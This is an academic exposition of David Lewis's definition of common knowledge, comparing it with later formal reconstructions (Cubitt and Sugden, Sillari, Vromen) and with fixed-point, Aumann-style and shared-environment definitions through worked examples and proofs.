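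The second kind of gap is between reason and belief. Suppose a café has a legible notice above the counter saying that it takes only cash. Two customers sit facing it for an hour, but they are busy talking and neither reads it. If sitting in front of a legible notice is enough to have reason to believe what it says, then both customers have that reason, and the arrangement of the room indicates to each of them that they both do. It is then common knowledge in Lewis's sense that the café takes only cash. Yet neither customer believes it, and both get out their cards to pay.

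Some readers will think this result is wrong, and they can reply that the customers have no reason to believe anything about the notice until they notice it. Lewis supports this reply when he says that people who are rational enough will form the beliefs they have reason to form. Perfectly rational customers could still miss the notice, so his remark fits better if having a reason requires having taken in the evidence. Cubitt and Sugden's account also suggests this requirement, since it derives reasons from what is self-evident a priori or through observation.

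This stricter reading makes the existence of a basis depend partly on the customers' minds, because the notice counts only once they have taken it in. That weakens one attraction of Lewis's definition, which is that reasons are not mental states, so one can look at the room and the notice without asking what anyone is thinking. The customers still don't need to have formed every belief in question. Suppose both have read a second notice, which says that the café closes on public holidays, and both know that tomorrow is one. Even on the strict reading, they have reason to believe that the café will be closed tomorrow, but they might not believe it if neither has put the two facts together.

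Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge", and the station and café examples both support him. In a footnote to a 1978 article on truth in fiction, he recommended the definition in *Convention* as a better definition of what he was now calling "overt belief". That name is not quite right either, since the café customers have no belief. Vromen thinks "common reason to believe" would better suit the series of reasons that a basis generates, and some other writers already use it.

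### The definition and the hierarchy

Lewis's definition of common knowledge consists of the three conditions, although he is often credited with defining it as an infinite hierarchy of knowledge about knowledge. *Convention* does contain an infinite series, but it is a series of reasons to believe, which Lewis derives from the existence of a basis. Vromen accordingly calls the claim that a basis generates the series "Lewis's theorem". The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also treats the finite set of conditions as Lewis's official definition, though elsewhere it names him alongside Schiffer as someone who characterised common knowledge by the hierarchy.

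A basis and the series are easy to confuse because the series makes a basis useful for explaining what people expect of one another. But they have to be checked differently. If each pair of people is counted separately, Lewis's conditions for Clare and Hugo consist of eight claims: two about reasons, four about what A indicates about those reasons, and two about what A indicates about Hugo's return. For a class of 30 students, the conditions consist of 960 claims. The iterated definition has infinitely many levels, and the third level alone has 27,000 sentences for the same class.

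The conditions also refer to something outside people's heads, such as a conversation, an announcement or a pennant. The iterated definition describes what people know about one another but not how they came to know it. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* emphasizes this difference, arguing that we can use Lewis's theory to study how common knowledge arises because it describes reasoning available to the people involved.

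Defining common knowledge by the basis rather than the series can also change which cases count. Cranefield and colleagues describe Lewis's conditions as sufficient but not necessary for common knowledge in the traditional, iterated sense. In Lewis's own text they are both necessary and sufficient, because they define the term. Suppose a group had reasons at every order of the series, each from a separate source, but no single state of affairs met the three conditions. By Lewis's definition, the group would not have common knowledge.

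## How Lewis's conditions yield the infinite hierarchy

Clare and Hugo's conversation meets three conditions, and Lewis uses them to derive an endless series of reasons for belief. Clare and Hugo each have reason to believe that Hugo will return, each have reason to believe that both have reason to believe it, and so on. The derivation repeats the same two steps at every order.

One is the principle of detachment, which turns what A indicates to Clare into something she has reason to believe. The other takes her from her own conclusions to Hugo's. If A indicates to her that Hugo will return, and also that Hugo has reason to believe that A holds, then A indicates to her that Hugo has reason to believe he will return. In general, for any members i and j and any proposition q:

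if Ind_i(A, R_j(A holds)) and Ind_i(A, q), then Ind_i(A, R_j(q)).

Lewis uses this principle without proving it. For want of a standard name, call it the *missing principle*.

### The first three orders

Vromen sets out the derivation line by line. Each line holds for all members i, j and k, who need not be different people.

| Line | Claim | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ind_i(A, p) | Condition 3 |
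| 2 | R_i(p) | Condition 1, line 1 and detachment |
| 3 | Ind_i(A, R_j(p)) | Condition 2, line 1 and the missing principle |
| 4 | R_i(R_j(p)) | Condition 1, line 3 and detachment |
| 5 | Ind_i(A, R_j(R_k(p))) | Condition 2, line 3 and the missing principle, with R_k(p) as q |
| 6 | R_i(R_j(R_k(p))) | Condition 1, line 5 and detachment |

Lines 2, 4 and 6 are the first three orders. If i is Clare and j is Hugo, line 4 means that Clare has reason to believe that Hugo has reason to believe he will return. If k is Clare again, line 6 means that she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that she has reason to believe he will return.

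Six lines followed by "and so on" don't prove the result for every order, so Vromen adds an induction. It shows that A indicates p, R_j(p), R_j(R_k(p)) and so on to every member, for every finite string of names. For the empty string, this is condition 3. If A indicates one of these propositions, q, to every member, then by condition 2 and the missing principle, A also indicates R_j(q) to every member, for any member j. The claim therefore holds for strings that are one name longer, and so for strings of any length. By condition 1 and detachment, every member then has reason to believe each of these propositions.

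The induction is about what A indicates, and reasons are derived only at the end. Clare's third-order reason doesn't depend on her second-order reason, because she derives each from A by a separate use of detachment. If she learns that the man she spoke to was Hugo's twin brother, she loses all these reasons at once.

The lines in the table are about individual people. To have reason to believe that *everyone* has reason to believe p, Clare must also be able to combine her reasons for several propositions into a reason for their conjunction. Assuming that she can is safe for two people but less so for a stadium, where she might have reason to believe of each spectator that he heard the announcement, and also have reason to believe that somebody missed it.

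### What Lewis left out

Lewis starts his argument for the missing principle by remarking that what A indicates to people depends on their inductive standards and background information. If A indicates to Clare that Hugo will return, and Hugo shares her standards and information, A must indicate the same thing to Hugo. Lewis infers that if Clare has reason to believe that Hugo shares her standards and information, A indicates to her that Hugo has reason to believe he will return.

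The premise is about what A indicates to Hugo, but the conclusion is about what A indicates to Clare. To connect them, Clare needs reason to believe that A indicates to Hugo that he will return, and the fact that it does so isn't enough to give her that reason. She could infer this from their similarity if she also has reason to believe that A indicates to her that he will return, which is a claim about her own standards. She would then have to combine the result with what A indicates to her about Hugo's evidence. Each step is plausible, but Lewis doesn't spell them out. Vromen notes that Lewis gives no formal proof of the missing principle from his definition of indication or his remarks on standards, and therefore treats it as an axiom.

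The principle can fail, as it does for the two sailors who each think the other regards the red pennant as decoration. Their situation meets Lewis's three conditions, so lines 1 and 2 hold for them, but line 3 does not. Repairing the argument requires a further condition that these sailors do not meet.

### Indication as a rule of inference

In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, Cubitt and Sugden reconstruct Lewis's theory with explicit axioms. On their reading, A indicates p to Clare when a deductive or inductive rule of reasoning she accepts lets her infer p from "A holds".

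They call A a *reflexive common indicator* of p in a group when four conditions hold for all members i and j and every proposition q:

1. if A holds, then R_i(A holds);
2. Ind_i(A, R_j(A holds));
3. Ind_i(A, p);
4. if Ind_i(A, q), then R_i(Ind_j(A, q)).

Condition 1 differs slightly from Lewis's because it is conditional. A fire alarm's ringing can be a reflexive common indicator of a fire even on a day when the alarm is silent, since everyone would hear it if it rang. The series of reasons follows only when A holds.

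Under condition 4, the *shared-standards premise*, if A indicates something to Clare, she has reason to believe that it indicates the same thing to Hugo. The formula requires only that each member have such a reason, and they could be wrong about one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the condition a stronger reading, that whatever A indicates to one member, it indicates to all.

To get the missing principle, Cubitt and Sugden need one further axiom about how people reason about each other:

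if Ind_i(A, R_j(A holds)) and R_i(Ind_j(A, q)), then Ind_i(A, R_j(q)).

Suppose that A indicates q to Clare, and also indicates to her that Hugo has reason to believe that A holds. By the shared-standards premise, she has reason to believe that A indicates q to Hugo. This and the indication about Hugo's reason to believe A are the two conditions the axiom requires, so A indicates to Clare that Hugo has reason to believe q.

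Their defence of the axiom, which Vromen quotes, assumes only that Clare can make deductions. If she has reason to believe that Hugo's rules take him from A to q, she has reason to believe that *if* he has reason to believe A, he has reason to believe q. So if her own rules take her from A to "Hugo has reason to believe A", they also take her to "Hugo has reason to believe q". This leaves the shared-standards premise as the only controversial part of Lewis's argument.

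Cubitt and Sugden also list axioms that this derivation doesn't use. One of them makes indication transitive: if A indicates B and B indicates q, then A indicates q. This is doubtful for inductive reasoning. To most people, Pingu's being a penguin indicates that he is a bird, and his being a bird would indicate that he flies, but his being a penguin doesn't indicate that he flies. Lewis's theorem holds even if we reject this axiom.

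Vromen objects to the underlying idea of a logic that each person accepts. He questions the requirement that this logic be consistent, and also the requirement, in Cubitt and Sugden's 2014 work on games, that it contain every valid rule of deduction, so that everyone has reason to believe every tautology. Since Lewis thinks that sufficiently rational people believe what they have reason to believe, they should then believe every tautology that isn't too hard to work out. Vromen doubts this, but the problem seems minor. Most people have never thought about most simple tautologies, and Lewis can put that down to a lack of attention or interest. The consistency requirement is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to describe passengers who hear "platform 4" while reading "platform 7".

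### A possible-worlds version

Sillari (2005), in *A Logical Framework for Convention*, tries to keep Lewis's distinction between reasons and beliefs in a possible-worlds model. Peter Vanderschraaf's earlier set-theoretic version replaces both with knowledge. In Sillari's model, someone has reason to believe a proposition when it is true in every world compatible with her reasons. Indication becomes a relation between two propositions, so the model doesn't treat states of affairs as a separate category.

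Vromen argues that Sillari's principle of detachment conflicts with his truth condition for indication. Under that condition, one proposition indicates another to someone exactly when she has reason to believe the first and the material conditional from the first to the second is true.

Two worlds are enough to show the conflict. In the actual world, Hugo promised to return and will return. Clare's reasons leave open only one world, in which he promised but won't return, perhaps because she has misleading evidence that his employer has sent him abroad. She has reason to believe that he promised, since he did in that world. The conditional "if he promised, he will return" is true in the actual world because he will return. By the truth condition, his promise therefore indicates to her that he will return, and by detachment she has reason to believe that he will. But he doesn't return in the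 only world her reasons leave open, so she has no reason to believe that he will.

The mistake is to let indication depend on whether the conditional is true rather than on what Clare has reason to think. The axioms that Vromen attributes to Sillari have the even stranger consequence that everyone has reason to believe every truth. Suppose the number of grains in a salt cellar is even. On Sillari's account, everyone has reason to believe any tautology, such as that it is either raining or not raining. The conditional "if it is either raining or not raining, the number of grains is even" is true, so by one of his axioms the tautology indicates to everyone that the number is even. By detachment, everyone then has reason to believe that the number is even. The same argument works for any truth.

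Sillari's proof of Lewis's theorem has a separate problem. He uses reachability, the test from the model of Ann and Bob's numbers, by which there is common reason to believe p at a world if p is true at every world that can be reached through a chain of the members' open possibilities. He argues by induction on the length of the chain, and each step relies on Lewis's conditions holding at the new world. That is unjustified if he assumed the conditions only for the actual world. If he assumed them for every world, Vromen points out, the induction is unnecessary and the result trivial.

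If the conditions hold in every world, they hold in every world that anyone leaves open. So everyone has reason to believe that A indicates p to everyone, has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe this, and so on. Assuming the conditions for every world therefore assumes the shared-standards premise at every order, although Sillari doesn't state it as a premise.

One could require that Clare have reason to believe the conditional, rather than that it be true. Detachment would then be safe, but the premise about shared standards would have to be made explicit again. Vromen reads indication this way, although he gives up possible worlds.

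### Reasons made of other reasons

Vromen builds on Lewis's remark that Hugo's reason to believe that he will return is his reason to believe that A holds, which treats reasons as things that can be the same or different. To make this exact, Vromen uses a form of *justification logic*, in which formulas can name the justification for a claim. Logicians originally developed this kind of logic to reason about mathematical proofs. R_i(p) now means that there is some reason for i to believe p. The *application rule* combines a reason to believe a conditional with a reason to believe its first part to give a compound reason to believe its second part.

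Since A indicates p to Clare when she has a reason to believe "if A, then p", detachment follows directly from the application rule. The missing principle takes five steps:

1. Clare has a reason to believe "if A, then p", by condition 3.
2. She therefore has a reason to believe that Hugo has a reason to believe "if A, then p", by the shared-standards premise.
3. She has a reason to believe that Hugo's reasons combine as hers do, so she has a reason to believe "if Hugo has a reason to believe A, he has a reason to believe p".
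4. By condition 2, she has a reason to believe "if A, then Hugo has a reason to believe A".
5. Putting the conditionals in steps 4 and 3 together, she has a reason to believe "if A, then Hugo has a reason to believe p".

On Vromen's reading, step 5 is what it means for A to indicate to Clare that Hugo has reason to believe p. Vromen can prove Cubitt and Sugden's axiom about reasoning about others instead of assuming it.

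Vromen assumes that people have reason to believe tautologies of only two simple forms, not every tautology. One form joins two propositions with "and", and the other chains two conditionals. He also makes the assumption about other people's reasons in step 3. He cites psychological evidence that conjunction is the easiest connective to reason with and that preschool children can chain inferences.

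The system also allows conflicting reasons, which has an awkward result that Vromen doesn't discuss. A passenger at the station may have one reason to believe that the train will leave from platform 4 and another to believe that it won't. By the assumption about "and", she then has a reason to believe that it both will and won't leave from platform 4. Vromen could avoid this without losing the theorem. He uses the assumption only to join two conditionals before chaining them, and he could instead assume a reason to believe "if α implies β, then if β implies γ, α implies γ". He could then chain the conditionals by using the application rule twice.

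The bridge example seems less of a problem once the shared-standards premise is added. Even if Clare has a reason to believe that if Hugo spoke, the bridge is closed, she has no reason to believe that Hugo has a reason to believe this conditional. The shared-standards premise therefore fails for the closure, and the series does not go beyond the first order.

For the same reason, the premise should not cover *every* proposition. If it did, Clare's private information about the bridge alone would stop her conversation with Hugo from making anything public, including his return. Vromen notes that the proof needs the premise only for p and the propositions in the series above it. Bozdag and Roy state the premise for all propositions and write indication as a conditional between reasons. They say that an exact version would need a defeasible conditional, but do not pursue this.

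### Do shared standards have to be public already?

Even in its restricted form, the shared-standards premise covers infinitely many propositions. A variation on the pennant example shows why this matters. The club secretary has privately told each of the sailors, Ines and Tom, that a red pennant means the race is off, and that the other sailor knows the signal but thinks nobody else does. They now stand together looking at the pennant.

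Ines has reason to believe that the pennant indicates to Tom that the race is off, and Tom has reason to believe the same about her. The premise therefore holds for p, and each has second-order reason to believe, that is, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe the race is off. But as far as Ines can tell, Tom thinks she takes the pennant for decoration. The premise therefore fails for the proposition "Ines has reason to believe that the race is off", and the hierarchy fails at the third order, because Ines has no reason to believe that Tom has reason to believe that *she* has reason to believe the race is off. As with the whispering professor, the secretary could arrange a failure at any order he chose.

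Lewis could reply that Ines and Tom don't have reason to believe that they share background information. Ines knows that both of them know the signal, and she has reason to believe that Tom doesn't know this. The reply seems right, but it makes the premise much stronger than it sounds, because the shared background information then has to include information about who has which information, and about who has information about that.

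This could make the explanation circular. When Bozdag and Roy use Lewis's definition to explain what it is for something to be public between two ideal reasoners, they assume that the two share standards of reasoning and that it is *public* between them that they are ideal reasoners. Even if this publicity had a further basis, such as a lesson that all the sailors attended together, deriving the series from the lesson would require a shared-standards premise about the lesson.

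The circle can be avoided because the premise is a condition on each person separately, and Clare can satisfy all of it with one general attitude. She takes it that anybody in Hugo's place would draw the same conclusions from A as she does, including conclusions about what other people have reason to believe. She doesn't have to check this order by order, just as we can conclude that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus exactly n times, for any positive n, without checking each number. Her justification might simply be long experience of people who turned out to reason much as she does, and that experience need not have been public. On this view, people start by assuming that others are like themselves, and Ines and Tom don't because the secretary gave them evidence to the contrary.

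This answer seems to save Lewis from circularity, although it needs an account of when people are entitled to take others to be like themselves. It also limits his theory to explaining how a particular fact becomes public among people who already have reason to regard one another as alike, and leaves open how they came to have that reason.

### From reasons to beliefs

People act on what they actually believe, so having reason to believe something isn't enough to get Clare to the meeting place tomorrow. Lewis's series can be infinite without anybody thinking infinitely many thoughts because, as he remarks, it is a chain of implications. But someone has to form a belief, so Lewis adds premises about rationality. People are rational in his sense to the extent that they come to believe what they have reason to believe. He does not mean that they maximise payoffs or have unlimited powers of deduction.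 Beliefs of higher orders require a higher degree of this rationality.

Clare needs more than her own rationality to form beliefs about what Hugo believes. If she believes everything she has reason to believe, she will believe that Hugo has *reason* to believe p. To conclude that he does believe p, she also needs reason to think that he is rational enough to have formed the belief. In the café with the cash-only notice, one customer might read the notice and see that her friend is too busy talking to look up. She can believe that her friend has reason to believe the café takes only cash, at least on the more generous reading of "reason", and still expect her friend to try to pay by card.

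At the next order, Clare needs reason to believe that Hugo believes that she believes p. So she needs reason to believe that he considers her rational enough to believe p, and that he is rational enough to form a belief about her belief. Each further order adds another requirement about how people view one another's rationality.

Cubitt and Sugden work out what meeting all these demands at once would require. They assume that everyone is a *faultless reasoner*, who believes everything she has reason to believe, and that A is a basis for common knowledge of this as well as of p. They also assume that if A indicates two propositions to someone, it indicates their conjunction, and that if it indicates a proposition, it indicates whatever that proposition entails.

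Line 3 of the derivation is that A indicates to Clare that Hugo has reason to believe p. A also indicates to her that Hugo is faultless. Together these entail that Hugo believes p, so A indicates to her that he believes p. By detachment she has reason to believe this, and since she is faultless, she does believe it. The third order follows by applying the missing principle to "Clare believes p" instead of p and repeating the argument. Continuing in this way gives common belief at every order.

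Cubitt and Sugden acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic and go beyond what Lewis intended. The assumptions also require it to be public that everyone reasons faultlessly. Even if Clare and Hugo both reasoned perfectly, that wouldn't be enough if either suspected the other of failing to do so.

Margaret Gilbert's 1989 account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, idealises in a different way. She gives each person an imaginary *smooth-reasoner counterpart*, who perceives what the person perceives, and also that all the counterparts are smooth reasoners, but has no limits of time, memory or reasoning ability. The counterparts can go through the whole series, but it doesn't follow that the people themselves know everything their counterparts work out, and Gilbert doesn't explicitly claim that they do. Much like Lewis's reasons, the counterparts show what follows from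 a situation but leave open what real people believe.

Sillari's model is better suited to people whose beliefs stop at a low order. He gives each person an *awareness set*, a list of sentences, and someone believes a sentence when she has reason to believe it and it is on her list. Suppose Clare's list contains "Hugo will return", "Hugo believes that he will return" and "Hugo believes that Clare believes that he will return", but no longer sentences of this kind. Then she can have beliefs of the first three orders and none above them, even though she has reason to believe the sentences of every higher order. To believe the second and third sentences, she also needs reason to believe that the relevant sentences are on Hugo's list, because he can believe only what is on it.

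The lists must contain sentences, not events, although the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes them as sets of events. In the model of the quarrel at dinner, every level of mutual knowledge is the same event, so if the lists contained events, someone aware of one level would be aware of all of them.

This part of Sillari's account doesn't depend on his treatment of indication, and one could combine it with Cubitt and Sugden's reasons or Vromen's. But Cedric Paternotte, who has his own probabilistic version of Lewis's theory, objects that it explains little, because it reduces rationality to a list that the theorist simply writes down. The objection seems fair, since the list records that Clare's beliefs stop at the third order but doesn't explain why.

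Vromen suggests the answer may lie in how the reasons are built. Each new order requires several more uses of the application rule, so the compound reasons become more complex, and turning them into beliefs may take more and more rationality. His formal system supports this only in part. In his proof, Clare's first-order reason has two parts, and her second-order reason has six. But her third-order reason also has six, if the reason that the shared-standards premise gives her is counted as a single part. The complexity grows only if that part contains her reasons from the order below, and the premise doesn't specify what it contains.

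Another explanation is that Clare has less and less reason to think Hugo holds each successive belief in the series. She has excellent reason to think he has noticed that he made a promise, and good reason to think he realises she heard it. She has little reason to think he has considered whether she believes that he believes that she expects him. Even if she reasoned faultlessly, her beliefs about his beliefs would stop soon after she ran out of reasons to think he had formed any. She could still believe, at any order she considered, that he had *reason* to believe the next proposition in the series.

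## Fixed-point definitions and their relation to Lewis's

Economists and logicians have found other definitions that, like Lewis's, avoid listing the levels. These use only states, events and what people know at each state, so we can work out exactly how they are related. We can also translate Lewis's definition into the same terms and compare it with them, although the translation loses something.

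### Aumann's definition

Aumann defined common knowledge by merging people's overlapping cells into blocks. A fact is common knowledge if it is true throughout the block that contains the actual state. These blocks are the cells of a partition called the *meet*, which is the finest partition that is *coarser* than everyone's. A partition P is coarser than a partition Q if every cell of Q lies inside a cell of P.

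The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives a variation on the barbecue puzzle. Cathy, Jennifer and Mark are at the picnic, and the cook makes an announcement only if he sees at least two messy faces. All three know his rule. If Cathy sees two clean faces, the cook will be silent whether or not she is messy, and if she sees two messy faces, he will speak either way. In both cases she can't tell whether she is messy. If she sees one clean face and one messy one, he will speak only if she is messy too, so she can tell from whether he speaks.

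The same is true of Jennifer and Mark. So the state in which everyone is clean shares a cell with each of the three states in which exactly one face is messy, and the state in which everyone is messy shares a cell with each of the three states in which exactly two are. No cell contains both a state in which the cook speaks and a state in which he doesn't. The meet of the three partitions therefore has two cells, "at most one messy face" and "at least two messy faces".

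When two or more faces are messy, it is common knowledge that at least two are, and that at least one is. When only Cathy's face is messy, it isn't common knowledge that at least one is, because the meet's cell includes the state in which everyone is clean.

The meet must be coarser than everyone's partition because otherwise it would separate states that somebody can't tell apart. It must be the finest such partition because a coarser one would miss some common knowledge. For example, if we put all eight states in one cell, the cook's announcement would make nothing public.

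### Self-evident events

M(X) is the event that everyone knows X, which is level 1 of mutual knowledge of X. An event X is *self-evident* if everyone knows it whenever it occurs, so that X ⊆ M(X). At the picnic, "at least two faces are messy" is self-evident, but "at least one face is messy" isn't, because if only Cathy's face is messy, she doesn't know that any face is. The economist Paul Milgrom called self-evident events "public events" in 1981, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also gives a later name, "common truisms".

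When each person's cells partition the states, the self-evident events are exactly the cells of the meet and their unions. Suppose X is self-evident and occurs at some state. Everyone knows X there, so X contains everyone's cell at that state. The same holds at every state in those cells, and so on, so X contains every state reachable from the original one. These states make up the cell of the meet that contains the original state. Conversely, a cell of the meet contains everyone's cell at each of its states, so everyone knows it whenever it occurs.

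We can therefore restate Aumann's definition without partitions: a fact is common knowledge when some self-evident event occurs and implies it. The fact itself needn't be self-evident. For example, when all three diners are messy, it is common knowledge that at least one is, because the self-evident event "at least two are messy" implies it.

Lismont and Mongin (1995), in *Belief closure*, adapt this definition to belief. They call a proposition *belief-closed* if everyone believes it in every state where it is true. A proposition is common belief when everyone believes some belief-closed proposition that implies it. The belief-closed proposition need not be true, because a group can share a false belief.

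### The greatest fixed point

In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's silk gown. She glares at him, and he says that it was his fault. Both of them already knew this. But now they are in a setting in which both have heard him say so, and both know that they are in this setting. This is the circle in Harman's definition, which Barwise made exact with an equation. For a fact F, the event X that F is common knowledge should satisfy

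X = M(F ∩ X).

In words, F is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both F and that F is common knowledge. A solution is a *fixed point* of the function that takes X to M(F ∩ X), because the function maps it to itself.

One reason to define common knowledge as a fixed point is that it shouldn't need further common knowledge to support it. Mutual knowledge generates a regress, but Lismont and Mongin observe that we expect common knowledge not to. If it is common knowledge that the waiter was at fault, then he and the guest both know that it is common knowledge, and neither has anything left to find out about what the other knows about it.

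Logicians have a more practical reason. In a formal language whose sentences are all finite, they can't write down the conjunction of infinitely many levels, but they can write down an axiom and a rule. According to the *fixed-point axiom*, if F is common belief, everyone believes F and believes that F is common belief. According to the *rule of induction*, if a statement's truth guarantees that everyone believes it, then the statement is common belief whenever everyone believes it.

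The equation can have several solutions, so it does not define common knowledge by itself. The empty event, which occurs in no state, is always a solution if knowledge implies truth. If X is empty, F ∩ X is empty too, and nobody can know something that is true in no state. For the quarrel at dinner, the empty event and the quarrel itself are both solutions. If we chose the empty event, the quarrel would never be common knowledge.

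Excluding the empty event can still leave more than one solution. Let F be the fact that there are three diners at the picnic, which is true in all eight states. The event that at least two faces are messy is a solution, since it occurs exactly when everyone knows both that it occurs and that there are three diners. But whether the number of diners is common knowledge shouldn't depend on how many faces are messy. We therefore want the *greatest* solution, which contains all the others. Here it contains all eight states.

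A greatest solution exists if knowledge is monotone. Call an event X *self-supporting* for F if X ⊆ M(F ∩ X), which means that whenever X occurs, everyone knows that F and X both occur. Let G be the union of all self-supporting events.

1. Each self-supporting event X lies inside G, so by monotonicity X ⊆ M(F ∩ X) ⊆ M(F ∩ G). Since this is true of every such X, G ⊆ M(F ∩ G), and G is self-supporting.
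2. By monotonicity again, M(F ∩ G) ⊆ M(F ∩ M(F ∩ G)). So M(F ∩ G) is self-supporting too and must lie inside G.
3. Therefore G = M(F ∩ G). Every other solution is self-supporting, so it lies inside G.

This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem about monotone functions. *A Monad-Based Formalization of Common Knowledge* (2026) uses a category-theoretic version of the theorem to define common knowledge as a greatest fixed point, starting from hierarchies of knowledge indexed by sequences of people.

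The proof also lets us show that F is common knowledge at a state without solving the equation, by finding one self-supporting event that occurs there. If knowledge implies truth and people can combine two things they know, the self-supporting events are exactly the self-evident events that imply F. The definition by self-evident events then picks out the same states as the greatest fixed point, and so does Aumann's definition when partitions represent people's information.

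Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2007), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, prove by induction that a fixed point X also guarantees every level of mutual knowledge of F. Whenever X occurs, everyone knows F, so level 1 holds. Everyone also knows X, so if X guarantees some level, everyone knows that this level holds, and the next level holds too. With partitions, the greatest fixed point is the same event as C(F), but under weaker assumptions the two can differ.

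Aumann defined common knowledge by the meet and also gave a test by reachable states. Lismont and Mongin say that one could class the meet as a circular definition and reachability as an iterated one, but they find this far-fetched because the two are so obviously equivalent in Aumann's framework. They seem right, so a model with partitions is poorly suited to finding differences between the families of definitions.

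### Barwise's shared environment

Barwise's *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988) compares the iterated and fixed-point definitions with a "shared environment" approach. A shared environment is a *situation*, meaning a limited part of the world. In Schiffer's example, which Vromen quotes, two people dine opposite each other with a conspicuous candle between them. On this approach, it is common knowledge that there is a candle on the table because a situation includes both the candle and each diner's knowledge of that same situation.

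Such a situation is hard to represent mathematically because it has to be part of itself. Barwise treats situations as sets of facts. Let s₀ be the set whose only member is the fact that there is a candle on the table. The shared situation s then contains, for each diner, the fact that the diner knows everything in s₀ and everything in s. Ordinary set theory doesn't allow a set to be built out of itself. Lismont (1995), in *Common Knowledge*, explains that Barwise therefore used a different set theory, with an "anti-foundation axiom", in which an equation like the one defining s has exactly one solution.

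Barwise concludes that no two of the three approaches are equivalent. He considers the fixed point the best analysis of the ordinary notion, but thinks shared environments help explain how people use common knowledge. Lismont's presentation of the model shows one difference between the two. The fixed point requires the diners to have certain information in common, but they needn't have it from the same situation. The candle can be common knowledge even if one diner knows a situation in which it is also dripping and the other doesn't, provided each diner's situation contains enough to support s.

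Lewis's conditions closely resemble the definition of a self-evident event, and translating them makes the connection exact. His basis, such as a conversation or an announcement, nevertheless seems more like a shared environment than a solution of an equation.

### Lewis's definition in the same terms

Vanderschraaf's translation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry follows, replaces reasons to believe with knowledge and states of affairs with events. F is common knowledge at a state if some event A occurs there and meets these conditions for every member i of the group:

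1. i knows A at that state;
2. K_i(A) ⊆ K_i(M(A)), so whenever i knows A, she knows that everyone knows A;
3. K_i(A) ⊆ K_i(F), so whenever i knows A, she knows F.

The members must also be *symmetric reasoners* with respect to A. This means that if i can conclude from A both that an event occurs and that j knows A, then i can also conclude from A that j knows the event occurs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* uses this requirement to derive the levels of mutual knowledge, but the derivation works without it. Condition 3 holds for every member at every state in the model, not just the actual one. So whenever j knows A, j knows F. By monotonicity, anyone who knows that j knows A also knows that j knows F.

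The translation is therefore stricter than Lewis's conditions. The two sailors meet those conditions even though each thinks the other takes the red pennant for decoration. In a model of knowledge, neither can rule out a state in which the other sees the pennant but doesn't know that the race is off, so the model must include such states, and condition 3 fails. Even without a premise about shared standards, the translation excludes the case that led later writers to add one.

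To relate a basis to a fixed point, suppose A is a basis for F at some state, and let B = M(A) be the event that everyone knows A.

1. B occurs at that state, by condition 1.
2. Whenever B occurs, each member knows A, so by condition 2 each member knows that everyone knows A. Everyone therefore knows B whenever it occurs, which makes B self-evident.
3. Whenever B occurs, each member knows A, so by condition 3 each member knows F.
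4. Whenever B occurs, then, everyone knows B and everyone knows F. If people can combine two things they know, everyone knows F ∩ B, so B is self-supporting.

B therefore lies inside the greatest fixed point, and F is common knowledge by that definition. The argument uses monotonicity and closure under finite conjunction, but not introspection, closure under infinite conjunction, or the assumption that whatever is known is true.

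The self-evident event is B, and A may occur without anyone noticing. Suppose a railway station announces every delay, but the loudspeaker sometimes fails. In state t, the train is on time. In state b, it is late and the station makes an announcement, but the loudspeaker is broken. In state h, it is late and everyone hears the announcement. The passengers can't tell t from b, but they can recognise h. Here A is the event that the station makes an announcement, {b, h}, which isn't self-evident because nobody hears anything in b. B is the event that everyone knows about the announcement, {h}, which is self-evident. So the announcement is a basis for common knowledge that the train is late in h, but not in b.

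The converse also holds if knowledge implies truth. Let G be the greatest fixed point for F, and let A be the event F ∩ G. Since G = M(F ∩ G) and people know only truths, G lies inside F ∩ G. So A and G are the same event, and everyone knows A exactly when it occurs. Condition 1 holds wherever A occurs, and condition 2 holds because M(A) = A. Condition 3 follows by monotonicity, since A implies F.

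The members are also symmetric reasoners. If someone knows an event E whenever she knows A, then A implies E. Everyone therefore knows E whenever A occurs, and everyone knows that the others know it.

So in this translation, F is common knowledge by Lewis's definition exactly when it is common knowledge by the fixed-point definition. If we replace knowledge with belief, F may be false at the actual state, in which case F ∩ G doesn't occur and can't be a basis. G will still meet the three conditions, as long as nobody falsely believes that she believes something.

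### What the translation loses

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Cubitt and Sugden (2003) hold that Lewis's and Aumann's accounts are "radically different and irreconcilable". The proofs above show that, in a model with partitions, the translated definition and Aumann's always agree on which facts are common knowledge. Cubitt and Sugden's objection is to the translation, particularly its treatment of indication.

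In the railway example, the train is late in exactly the states in which the station makes an announcement. "The train is late" and "the station makes an announcement" are therefore the same event, {b, h}, and the train's being late is a basis for common knowledge that the train is late. If we added a state in which the station announces a delay by mistake over a broken loudspeaker, these would be two different events, and the lateness would still meet all three conditions in h. But on Lewis's definition, the passengers should have reason to believe that the train is late *by* having reason to believe that the basis holds, and their evidence is the announcement. Condition 3 depends only on the states in which people know each of two things, not on whether they know one because of the other.

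The converse proof shows that wherever there is common knowledge there is a basis, but it constructs that basis from the common knowledge itself, so it doesn't explain why the common knowledge exists. If someone asks why it is common knowledge among the passengers that the train is late, it doesn't help to answer that everyone knows it is late and that this is common knowledge. The proof can use such a basis because any set of states counts as an event. Lewis's "state of affairs" could be read this broadly, but he always seems to use it for something that people could notice and draw conclusions from.

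Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, keeps track of people's reasons, and the converse fails in his system. He distinguishes having a particular "witness" W (his term for a basis) as one's reason to believe something from having *some* true reason to believe it. Lewis's definition requires a single W that gives everyone their reasons at every order. Namachivayam instead uses the weakest proposition that implies p and that everyone has some true reason to believe whenever it is true. If that proposition is true, p can become what he calls common inductive knowledge.

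Lewis's condition is sufficient for this, because if W generates common knowledge of p, W also gives everyone a reason to believe that it does. Namachivayam denies that the condition is necessary, since people could have a different reason at each order.

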